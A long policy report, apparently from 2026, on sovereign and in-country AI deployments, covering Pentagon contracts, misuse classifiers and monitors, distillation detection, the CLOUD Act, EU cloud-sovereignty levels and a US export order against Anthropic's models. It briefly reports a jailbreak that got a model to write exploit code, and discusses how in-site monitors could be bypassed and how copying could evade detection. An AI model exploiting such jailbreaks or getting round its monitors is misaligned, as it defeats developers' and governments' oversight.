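OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a classified deployment in which the models run only in the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as a computer aboard a drone. OpenAI runs and updates the safeguards itself, including classifiers (programs that sort prompts or answers into permitted and suspicious ones). OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. OpenAI can end the contract if the government breaks its terms.

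OpenAI set three limits: no mass surveillance of Americans, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The contract allows all lawful purposes, and its weapons clause applies where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that the contract fixes the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes by the government cannot loosen the limits. Language added on 2 March rules out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought on the open market. OpenAI says intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

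OpenAI thinks this gives it more protection than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's, though it is judging its own deal. OpenAI does not say in its announcement whether the classifiers can block a request or only flag it, or how updates to them reach a classified network. Amodei reportedly called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was not neutral, since Anthropic was losing the customer that OpenAI had just signed with.

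Under Anthropic's design, the developer can neither see the work nor stop it, and nobody outside can interrupt the customer's system. Under OpenAI's, the developer can check whether the customer is keeping its promises, but the customer has to let the developer's people and software into its most sensitive system and can't use the models on equipment that has to work away from the cloud. For the health ministry, OpenAI's design would mean that a foreign company's classifiers, and perhaps some of its staff, read patient records.

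The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's classifiers within days of denouncing Anthropic's supposed veto, although on paper OpenAI has far more access to its models after delivery than Anthropic had. The Pentagon may have accepted the classifiers partly because OpenAI agreed to "all lawful purposes", so they check limits that the Pentagon had already accepted. A host government may likewise care more about who wrote the rules a supplier's filter applies than about whether the filter runs on its machines.

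The terms the other suppliers accepted are harder to judge. Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among the seven companies in the May announcement, and their contracts are not public. *One Government, Two Voices* (Lee and Ramsden, 2026) points out that the appeals court's question to Anthropic, whether it can affect its models before or after delivery, applies equally to all seven. A ministry buying from any of these companies could ask it that question in writing.

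### Isolation and misuse prevention

Isolation and misuse prevention conflict because some misuse is visible only across many requests. A police officer who asks a model to summarise one suspect's travel records may be doing ordinary work. If the force makes the same request for ten thousand members of an opposition party, it is probably persecuting them, but each prompt still looks routine. To catch this, someone has to keep the prompts for a while and review them together.

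Anthropic reportedly keeps data from its Fable 5 model for 30 days, which would give it time to review earlier activity. An isolated site can keep such records for just as long, but only the operator can read them, and the operator may be the one misusing the model. But if a developer kept 30 days of the health ministry's prompts, a foreign company would hold patient records, which many customers buy isolation to avoid.

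A safeguard can run inside the site without sending anything out. Claude Gov's monitor is a documented but weak example, since it only records scores that its developer never sees. A developer could go further by including a filter in the software that the key server requires before it releases the key. The model would not start without the filter, and the ministry's staff could remove it only by forging the attestation.

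Such a filter also could not account for new kinds of abuse until someone delivered an update, and a doctor whose legitimate question it blocked would have nobody to appeal to. It would give the supplier something close to the veto that the Pentagon feared, because the customer could not switch off a program that could stop its work.

The remaining difficulty is who reads the results. The protected machine could produce a signed monthly count of flagged requests in each category, without the prompts, and an inspector could carry it out on paper. The developer would then learn that something was wrong without knowing exactly what. A domestic body with access to the full logs, such as a court or a data protection authority, could investigate without exposing records to a foreign company. This would work where such bodies are independent of the ministry they supervise, but would help little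 in the countries where a developer has most reason to worry.

### Noticing a rival model trained on the answers

The host might also distill the model by training its own model on the answers. The limits on outgoing traffic that protect the weights do little to prevent this. Even a line limited to 100 kilobits a second could carry a million answers of 3,000 bytes each in less than three days.

In a connected deployment, the developer could look for unusual volumes of requests. If the country's hospitals normally request 10,000 summaries a day, a million extra requests in one week would multiply the traffic about fifteenfold. But engineers could spread those requests over a year, adding about 2,700 a day. That 27 per cent rise could pass for a new hospital joining the system.

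The content of the prompts would reveal more. Engineers building a general-purpose model want answers about mathematics, law, programming and much else, while a tool for summarising patient records should receive patient records. The developer can use this only if it, or a program it trusts, can read the prompts. With hardware like Amazon's, which is meant to hide prompts from the supplier, the developer may see little more than a count.

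At an isolated site the developer may not have a usage count either. Google's air-gapped system calculates charges on the site, so a contract priced by use could at least produce a total on an invoice, though a fixed-fee contract would not. The developer could also build a request limit into the approved software, set high enough for the hospitals' normal work, but slow copying would fit under any limit that left room for growth.

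Otherwise the developer has to look for evidence in the rival model itself. It could check whether the rival makes the same odd mistakes as its own model. If it had trained or configured its own model to slightly favour certain words, a statistical watermark, it could also test whether the rival shows the same bias. The host's engineers could weaken that signal by rewording the answers before training on them. The developer also needs access to the rival model, and a state that trained one for its own intelligence service would have no reason to release it.

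## Can foreign courts and agencies reach the data?

When a supplier can read a customer's data, a court with power over that supplier can often order it to hand the data over. If a developer keeps the health ministry's prompts to look for misuse, a prosecutor in the developer's home country could demand them. Putting the machines in the host country does less to prevent this than many customers expect, because under American law the duty to disclose depends on who controls the data, regardless of where it is stored.

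### The CLOUD Act

In March 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, ending a dispute with Microsoft over a warrant in a drug case. Microsoft had refused to hand over data it kept on a server in Ireland, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the existing law did not extend to data stored abroad. The Supreme Court was considering the case when Congress changed the law.

The new provision, in Title 18 of the U.S. Code (*Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), requires a provider to preserve, back up or disclose customers' communications and records in its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. It applies to companies that offer communications, storage or computing services to the public, which would ordinarily include a cloud company that runs an AI model for its customers.

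According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019), U.S. investigators seeking the contents of communications must convince an independent judge that there is probable cause to believe a specific crime has occurred and that the account contains evidence of it. The court must also have jurisdiction over the company. Foreign companies can be subject to U.S. jurisdiction, and this is more likely the more business they direct at the United States.

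The department argues that the Act is not unusual, since France, Spain, the United Kingdom and others also claim the power to compel companies to produce data stored abroad. That is a fair point, and French courts might be able to order a French group to produce data from its data centre in Frankfurt. But American companies hold far more of Europe's data. The European Commission says three non-EU companies control over 70 per cent of the European cloud market.

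A company subject to two countries' laws may have to break one to obey the other. Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a foreign court's order is generally not grounds for transferring personal data unless it rests on an international agreement. The CLOUD Act lets the United States sign agreements with other countries that remove such conflicts for investigations of serious crime. Without such an agreement, prosecutors can still use the older treaty process and ask the other country's authorities to obtain the evidence under local law, which can take many months.

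Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a separate power, has let American intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a warrant for each person. This may be the greater worry for a foreign ministry or an army.

### One warrant for records in Frankfurt

Suppose an American prosecutor is investigating a clinic that billed American insurers for treatments it never gave. The clinic's patient records and the summaries the ministry's model wrote from them are on machines in Frankfurt. A US judge approves a warrant for the records and summaries.

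When an American company keeps the records in its own European data centre, the prosecutor serves the warrant on the company's headquarters. The company controls the records because its engineers can retrieve them, so it has to produce them. It can ask the court to weigh the conflict with European law, but may lose. A legal opinion that the University of Cologne wrote for the German interior ministry found that American companies' duty to disclose extends to data in EU data centres, according to *Cloud*, a November 2026 article in Germany's Digital-Magazin.

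**The American company's German subsidiary.** The prosecutor can serve the parent and argue that it controls its subsidiary's records. Hemmings, Srinivasan and Swire's *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control'* (2019) points out that the Act does not define control. In other kinds of litigation, some American courts have looked for a legal right to obtain the records, and others for a practical ability to do so. If the subsidiary has its own staff and encryption keys, and its directors answer to German law, the parent has a decent argument that it lacks control under either test. The prosecutor would reply that the parent owns the subsidiary and can replace the directors. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon owns through German companies, faces this legal uncertainty.

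**A partner-operated cloud.** If the records are in the German cloud that Thales owns and runs on Google's technology, Google can say it does not have them. The prosecutor would then need jurisdiction over the operator, which is hard to establish for a company that serves only German customers. Thales, the parent company, does business in the United States, so the prosecutor might also pursue it there, but would more likely end up sending a treaty request to Germany. The arrangement is weakest during repairs, because if a Google engineer can see records while helping to fix a fault, the prosecutor can argue that Google controls them. The operator should therefore keep customer data out of support sessions.

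When local staff run an isolated site, Google has no connection to the machines and no copy of the records. The ministry runs the system for itself and is not a public provider, so the prosecutor has to go through the treaty. However, Google also offers to operate its air-gapped product itself, and if its employees held the administrator accounts, a court could treat their access as Google's. Drives that leave the site for repair are another risk, so the ministry should destroy or wipe them first.

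In this example, a German court would probably grant the treaty request, because billing fraud is a crime in Germany too. The last two arrangements benefit the ministry by having a German judge decide. That matters less in a fraud case than when the two governments disagree, such as in an investigation of people whom only one of them regards as criminals.

### What the suppliers concede

In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, head of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry into public procurement. The senators asked whether he could guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French citizens' data to the American government without the French authorities' agreement. He said he could not, but that such a transfer had never happened.

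Microsoft's record suggests that the risk to any one customer is small, but a ministry that signs a ten-year contract is also relying on future administrations and courts. The ministry might not hear about a warrant in time to object, since American judges can forbid a company to tell its customer.

Meinhardt and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon have both committed to paying compensation if they disclose data in violation of the GDPR, and have pledged to contest orders to suspend service. A company that expects to pay compensation has a reason to fight a doubtful order. But these promises guarantee neither privacy nor continued service, because compensation does not make a patient's records private again and a court may uphold an order to suspend service.

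### What customer-held keys protect

If the customer encrypts the Frankfurt records with keys that it keeps outside the supplier's systems, as Microsoft's public cloud allows, the cloud company can give investigators only unreadable files in response to the warrant. The Justice Department accepts that CLOUD Act agreements do not solve this problem when only the user can decrypt the files. The agreements do not require decryption, but governments can still order it under their own laws.

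Encryption can keep the data from foreign courts and agencies only if the supplier cannot get the key. If the customer manages its keys through a service that the same supplier runs, the supplier may be able to use them, and a court could order it to.

Encryption keys protect stored records much better than records in use, because a model can't process text encrypted in the ordinary way. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are far too slow for a frontier model. To summarize a letter, for example, the server must first decrypt it, and for a few seconds both the letter and the finished summary are readable on a machine that the supplier may be running.

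Confidential computing narrows this gap. If the ministry's software releases the key only to a server that passes attestation, the supplier has no readable data to disclose unless it defeats its own protection. The CLOUD Act provision covers preserving, backing up and disclosing data, and does not mention altering a product to obtain more data.

The ministry also has to consider what data remains afterwards, because prompts, summaries and error reports can end up in logs that the customer's key does not cover. A supplier that deletes these logs at once has little to hand over, but it also loses the records it would need to detect misuse.

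### French, German and EU criteria

France's SecNumCloud certificate includes rules meant to protect data from foreign law. The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, requires the provider to have its head office in the EU. A single shareholder from outside the EU may own at most 24 per cent of the provider, and all such shareholders together at most 39 per cent. Foreign suppliers must also have no technical means of reaching the customer's data. American companies cannot qualify on their own, but they can supply the technology to a French company that does, which is the idea behind S3NS and Bleu.

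Germany's best-known cloud standard, the C5 criteria from its federal information security office, mainly concerns security. An auditor checks the provider's controls, and the provider must disclose where it processes data, which laws apply to it and how it handles official requests for data. C5 does not bar foreign owners, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have C5 reports. Since July 2024, German law has required such a report for cloud services that process patients' data for doctors, hospitals and health insurers. A hospital can therefore satisfy the rule with a service that the CLOUD Act covers.

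The European Commission developed its Cloud Sovereignty Framework, which has eight headings, to buy cloud services for itself. In April 2026 it used the framework to award contracts to four groups made up mostly of European providers. The framework does not bind a national health ministry, but the Commission's next proposal would.

### The four levels of the proposed EU law

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would set four levels for cloud services that public bodies buy. Governments would assess which level each of their activities needs. *Cloud* gives the share of government data that the Commission expects at levels 1 to 3, which leaves about 1 per cent for level 4. Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes the proposal as an attempt to scale up ideas already tried in SecNumCloud.

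| Level | Main requirements | Expected share of government data | Offers on American technology that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Provider established in the EU, with machines and data there | 70% | American companies' own European clouds |
| 2 | Proof that no foreign state can read the data or disrupt the service | 20% | American-owned clouds, if an auditor accepts the proof |
| 3 | No foreign control of the provider; staff with EU citizenship | 9% | Partner-operated clouds; American-owned ones only by exception |
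| 4 | No foreign control of the software either | About 1% | None that runs on Google's or Microsoft's software |

Level 1 does not require the provider to prevent foreign access. An American company could meet the criteria in its Frankfurt data centre and still have to answer the prosecutor's warrant. But OpenAI's standard European service might not meet the level 1 location rule, because its region includes Switzerland, which is outside the EU, and some processing may take place elsewhere. The ministry could waive that rule, but only explicitly.

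The CLOUD Act matters most at Level 2, where a foreign-controlled provider has to demonstrate that it has prevented its home country from reaching customer data. An auditor would therefore have to decide whether Amazon's separation of its German subsidiaries is enough to defeat a claim of "control", a term American law does not define.

The same level also conflicts with how developers protect their models. The provider has to block remote features that could seriously disrupt the software, and keep its assets in the EU. The Commission's list of audit evidence counts cryptographic material as an asset. A key server in the United States that can prevent the ministry's model from starting would seem to break both requirements. On a plain reading, the connection through which Amazon and Anthropic can stop Claude in a customer's data centre would seem to break them too. Developers that want to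 sell at this level may have to hold their keys in Europe and give up the power to withhold them on instructions from abroad.

S3NS, Bleu and Delos look like candidates for level 3, because European companies control them. They may use American software if they audit the source code of its security-relevant parts, block remote interference and have a plan for replacing it. Google or Microsoft would count as a subcontractor, and so trigger the ban on foreign control, only if it contributed to delivering the service and might need access to sensitive information. EU residents would have to provide technical support. An air-gapped Google system that a German company ran as a service could qualify in the same way. The Commission could also open level 3 to foreign-controlled providers, including American ones, by a separate legal act, an option that critics want removed.

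Level 4 excludes software whose design, maintenance and further development a foreign company effectively controls. Hardware is outside the criteria, so even a level 4 cloud could run on Nvidia's chips. The criteria do not mention model weights. If auditors treated them as software, no closed American model could run at level 4, and at level 3 the ministry's provider would have to include a replacement for Gemini or GPT in its migration plan. The final law should settle whether weights count as software, because that decides whether the most sensitive work can use a frontier model.

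None of this is law yet, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, still have to agree on a text. On 11 November the Parliament's two lead negotiators, Diego Solier and Reinier van Lanschot, presented a draft report, but it is not the Parliament's final position, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). At a meeting of ministers on 1 December, the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, welcomed the member states' progress, according to Infostart's *Megállapodtak a tagállamok a mobil műholdas szolgáltatásokról szóló rendelet általános megközelítéséről* (2026).

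The draft report would make a large difference to the health ministry. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* explains that the draft would replace each government's own judgement with a common list, which governments could depart from only with a documented reason. The list puts critical health-care information, tax records and social security records at level 3. It puts classified, defence and intelligence work at level 4, which the German armed forces' new Google cloud could not meet. The Council's draft excludes defence and national security from the law. The report would also give customers six months to leave a service that does not comply, which is a short time to move a hospital system.

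### The dispute over "sovereignty washing"

Critics call it "sovereignty washing" when a company sells a service as sovereign although the customer still depends on a foreign supplier or foreign law. Meinhardt and colleagues partly agree. They find that the products often give customers real control over where their data is and who handles it, but can also tie them more closely to American companies. Solier and van Lanschot make the same criticism of the Commission's proposal. They fear "label shopping", where providers get their label wherever the rules are easiest, and want accredited auditors to apply one standard across the EU.

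Suppliers object to the tests themselves. *Balancing sovereignty and innovation*, by the law firm CMS, calls ownership and jurisdiction blunt and arguably ineffective measures of risk. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) records that several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, worry about market access and consider it discriminatory. techUK, a lobby group for British technology companies, estimates that losing public contracts at levels 3 and 4 would cost the British economy about £20 billion to £22 billion over five years, assuming Britain gets no exception. techUK also doubts that European providers could meet the demand the law would create. That argument is harder to dismiss, because their share of the European market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has not recovered.

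Ownership is one of the main facts in deciding whether a foreign court can reach the data, because an American judge can issue orders to an American parent company, though CMS is right that ownership does not show whether a cloud is well run. A supplier-run cloud in Frankfurt should not be called sovereign in this respect, however good its encryption, but a partner-operated or isolated one has a reasonable claim to the label. The label is also too broad to help a buyer. S3NS can protect patient records from a warrant and still need Google for every new version of its software, so the ministry should ask each supplier which court could order it to disclose the records and what it would then be able to hand over.

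## Can the developer's own government cut the service off?

A supplier's government can order the supplier to stop serving a customer or to hand over the customer's data. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) calls the first power the "kill switch" and the second the "long arm". The two powers rest on different laws, so a ministry can be well protected against one and badly protected against the other. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to pull a working AI model off the market for the first time.

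### The order of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping hackers. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme could use it.

Three days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The company now needed a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, and for giving any foreign national access to them. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The order applied to both allies and rivals, and to Anthropic's own foreign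 employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, while its older models kept working.

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic wrote that it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit the flaw.

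Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence, that the technique was narrow, and that weaker models could do the same work. It later tested the last claim, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every model tried could reproduce the exploit, including Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic ran these tests in its own defence, but anyone with access to the same models can repeat them. The company did not dispute that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wanted a transparent process set out in a statute. It warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if applied as a general standard, halt nearly all new releases.

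### Was the order lawful?

The Commerce Department runs the main American system of export controls on civilian technology that also has military uses. It often sends a company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of sale. These letters had mostly concerned chips and chip-making equipment for named customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). A letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

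Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against supplying military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, which is an odd basis for a ban that also covered Canadian civilians.

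The main legal doubt is whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote use of cloud software was not an export, provided the customer received no technology or source code. Congress has been considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a user sends prompts and gets answers but never sees the model's weights or code. The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The essay considers this reply weak, because export rules do not treat releasing a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a determined engineer could reconstruct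 the source code from it.

An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a congressional committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to.

### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to some American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited a little longer.

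In return, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks more harmless coding work than before. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. Foreign customers took no part in these negotiations, although the new classifier applied to them too.

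The government can also delay a model without issuing an order. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that in the same weeks the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed. A foreign ministry waiting for the new model would have had to wait longer.

### The same order on the ministry's own machines

Nobody has reported that Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was deployed in-country in June, and Amazon began offering Claude in customers' data centres six months later. But suppose the health ministry had been using Fable 5 on machines in its own building to summarise patient records.

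The ministry would have had weaker legal arguments against the order than a customer using the model over the internet. The main objection to the order is that an online user receives no controlled technology. In an in-country deployment, the developer sends the weights abroad, and according to the Harvard essay, access to weights is probably a release of technology. Encryption complicates this because the ministry could not read the weights it was hosting, but sending them to another country still looks much more like an ordinary export than answering a prompt does. Lutnick's letter also covered transfers within a foreign country, so moving the model from one local company to another would have needed a licence.

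Whether the model would have kept running is a different matter from whether anyone could lawfully have supported it.

| Arrangement | Would the model keep running? | Could the supplier lawfully support it? | Could local staff lawfully carry on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reached over the internet | No | Not without a licence | There is nothing to run |
| Connected machines that the supplier runs | No; the supplier would have to stop the model | Not without a licence | There is nothing to run |
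| Partner-operated cloud | Probably, if the operator holds the weights and the key | Not without a licence | Untested |
| Isolated site with local staff | Yes, until it needs a restart, a repair or a key | Not without a licence | Untested |
| Isolated site that the supplier's staff run | Only as long as the staff keep it running | Not without a licence | Depends on whether the ministry can take over |

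With a connected deployment, the ministry would have lost the model on the first evening. Facing a 90-minute deadline and a threat of criminal penalties, Anthropic and Amazon would have stopped it over the network. The ministry's contract could not have prevented this, because a government order overrides a contract. If the machines had also held an older Claude model, it could have taken over the summaries that night, because the order named only two models. Someone would have needed to test it on patient records beforehand.

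At an isolated site, the developer has no network link through which to disable the model, so the doctors would have noticed no change. The ministry would already have had its copy, and a licence requirement for new exports does not obviously forbid using something already delivered. But the department also treated giving a foreigner access as an export, so an administrator who created a login for a new doctor might have needed a licence. No court has decided this question, and American prosecutors could do little to a ministry employee who ignored such a requirement.

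A private operator is more vulnerable to American pressure than the ministry is. American export rules can still apply to an American product after it leaves the country, and the American government can write to a local company as it wrote to Anthropic. A contractor that sells in the United States, buys American chips or borrows from American banks might stop running the system even if nothing at the site has failed. The ministry is safer if its own employees know how to run the system.

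The isolated site is safer still if Google's or Amazon's staff do not run it. If they did, a government order to cut off the service would force them to stop work or risk prosecution.

### Licences, updates and spare parts

An isolated system keeps running after a cut-off order, but not indefinitely. Software licences may be the first thing to run out. The Future of Technology Institute (FOTI), a Brussels think tank, cites a Swedish estimate that American cloud software would keep working for up to 30 days after sanctions, until its licences expired (Desmarais, 2026, *Europe's defence cloud reliance risks US 'kill switch,' think tank warns*). The estimate is for cloud software in general. A system built for isolation could have a much longer licence, so a buyer should ask when the licence expires and what happens then.

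Missing updates do damage more gradually. The ministry could use the same model for years, since patients' letters do not change much, but it could not safely leave known security holes open that long in a system that handles their records. The supplier could no longer send fixes for newly discovered flaws in the chips, and isolating the system keeps outside attackers away but does not stop a dishonest employee.

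A site that can keep running the model after the order may still be unable to restart it. If the site held no encrypted copy of the model and no key of its own, as may be the case with Cirrascale's single-server Gemini, one power cut would end the service, because delivering a replacement would be another export.

Hardware also fails. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the server's eight AI chips has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, and that the model needs all eight. The chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 per cent. The ministry could not easily replace a failed chip itself, because opening the machine may trigger the protection that erases the model. With a second server already loaded with the model, the chance of losing both within a year would be about 11 per cent, but a power cut would still wipe both. A buyer should ask the manufacturer for its actual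 failure rates.

Some suppliers have prepared for a cut-off. Chavez reports that Microsoft keeps a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if an order stopped its service. In November 2025 Delos Cloud, which runs Microsoft's technology for German public bodies, signed two agreements, one with Microsoft for that situation and one with Bleu, its French counterpart, for mutual help in a crisis (SAP's *Delos Cloud Forms Alliances with Bleu and Microsoft* (2025)). Delos gains the right to use the necessary Microsoft code in an emergency, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft and SAP sign deal to keep EU cloud running*.

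These agreements should keep e-mail, storage and user accounts running for some time. But the right covers Microsoft's cloud software, and neither company has announced anything similar for the weights of OpenAI's models. Delos's engineers would also have to find and fix flaws in a very large body of Microsoft's code, and having a copy of it would not give them the practice they need to do that.

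### Sanctions on a named customer

Export controls usually apply to a product, a destination or a type of user. Sanctions law instead lets the US Treasury name a person or an organisation, and American companies must then stop dealing with them. A sanctioned ministry would lose the older Claude models as well as the newest, along with support from every other American supplier.

The best-known case involves the International Criminal Court in The Hague. After the United States sanctioned its prosecutor, Karim Khan, over an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, Khan reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted e-mail. Microsoft told the British Parliament that the court itself had disconnected him. Chavez writes that the company later corrected that statement, after reports that it had warned the court to cut Khan off or lose the whole service. *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, by the French AI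 and Digital Council, an advisory body, says that Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the court, is also under sanctions and no longer has access to American digital services. It adds that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order.

These cases involved individuals at one institution and a country in open conflict with Washington. A German health ministry is an unlikely target for sanctions, but an interior ministry in a country with poor relations with Washington has more reason to plan for them. An isolated site would mostly give such a customer more time.

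### Export rules for weights

The US government tried to write a general rule for model weights before Lutnick's letter. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which combined new limits on chip exports with the first control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply. Two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025)).

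The Trump administration formally removed most of the Biden rule, including the category for weights, only on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It has not introduced another general control on weights. This makes it easier for a company like Google to send its models to customers' sites abroad, but it also means that a ministry cannot look up in advance which models might need a licence. The June order took effect the afternoon it arrived, while companies had four months to prepare for the Biden rule. A country that is on good terms with Washington and wants to plan ahead might well be better off with a strict published rule than with none.

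### Export rules for chips

Chips remain under much closer control. About 40 countries needed licences for advanced AI chips before November, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for smuggling chips to forbidden users. The requirement also covers transfers within those countries, so replacing a failed chip in Kuala Lumpur may need a US licence.

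The rule exempts chips that go to companies with American headquarters or an American parent, provided the seller reports the shipments. Machines that Amazon owns and runs in a Malaysian ministry's building seem more likely to qualify than machines the ministry buys for itself. Malaysia could therefore find it easier to get the arrangement that gives it less control.

A second part of the rule applies worldwide. A data centre needs a licence if it gives companies with headquarters in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more computing power than a limit set by BIS. The limit is 12 million in "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. The first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus would have about 253,000.

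WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the US restrictions apply to anyone who has the hardware, even if they did not import it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) counts a change from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a transfer, even if the chips do not move. If an American developer left a campus it ran in another country, the owner would need an American licence to rent most of the space to a Chinese company. A host country that owns its chips therefore still needs the US government's consent for some uses.

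The legal authority for a cutoff is also uncertain, since Congress has not passed the bill on remote access. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. In June the Commerce Department had acted without consulting other agencies. A foreign government trying to predict the next step has to follow several offices that do not always agree.

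### The promise to the UAE and the export programme

Unlike most customers, the United Arab Emirates has a promise from the Trump administration of continued access to American chips. The promise is part of a partnership between the two governments and is conditional on the UAE complying with security standards, audits and joint oversight meant to stop American technology from reaching other countries. Officials called the promise "ironclad" after the partnership's first working group met in spring 2026.

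Chavez points out that this is not a law. Officials have repeated the promise in public, so breaking it would be politically damaging. That gives it some value, but a later president could decide to accept the damage. The promise as he describes it also covers chips but not models. Lutnick's order a few months later applied to Emiratis just as it did to everyone else.

The American AI Exports Program could extend such promises to more countries. It gives diplomatic and financial support to groups of companies that export complete AI systems. Chavez proposes writing limits on cut-offs into these deals. Washington would state its reasons, give notice and a chance to fix the problem except in emergencies, and keep systems running in services such as health care. He wants Congress to eventually make these limits law, because a president can cancel an executive promise overnight and the legal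 power to cut off service remains.

Only the US government can limit its own power. It set a partial precedent with GPS when it stopped degrading the civilian signal in 2000 and later committed to building new satellites without the ability to do so. An isolated site with its own weights, key and spare parts offers similar protection because it does not depend on anyone's continued restraint, but few developers would deliver all of that to a foreign ministry.

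### What governments said after June

European politicians reacted within days. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. Anyone using the model did lose it, but it had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals can have come to rely on it. A similar order against a model in daily use for two years would do far more harm.

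On 16 June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that the domestic intelligence service would stop using software from the American company Palantir, and spoke of partners capable of "turning off the access tap" (Modern Ghana's *French spies break with data-analysis giant Palantir*). An intelligence service could hardly have planned such a move in the four days since the order, so the order probably influenced the speech more than the decision. The European Commission's proposed cloud law also predates the order by nine days. Chavez reports that leaders at the G7 summit that month discussed a channel through which vetted allies could regain access. So at least some allies preferred regaining the American models to doing without them.

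In India, two analysts at the Digital India Foundation drew a different conclusion in Mint. They propose that the government train small models, of 1 to 13 billion weights, in isolated data centres for single tasks such as detecting tax fraud. Models that size run on modest hardware, and no foreign order could withdraw them. They would be far weaker than Fable 5 at general work, which a tax office may not need.

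### The European defence clouds

Two months before the order, FOTI had tried to measure the danger by searching procurement records and defence ministries' websites in the 27 EU countries and Britain for American cloud companies. Its researchers rated 16 countries, including Germany, Poland and the United Kingdom, at high risk of a kill switch because their defence bodies buy directly from American companies. They rated seven more, including France, at medium risk because a European contractor builds on American technology. They rated only Austria as largely independent, and found too little information on the other four.

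The ratings are a better guide to who a country's suppliers are than to what would stop working in a cutoff. Many defence contracts are secret, and public records do not always show whether a system is isolated. Germany, for example, is in the high-risk group, but its armed forces have ordered air-gapped clouds from Google that nobody in the United States could switch off over a network.

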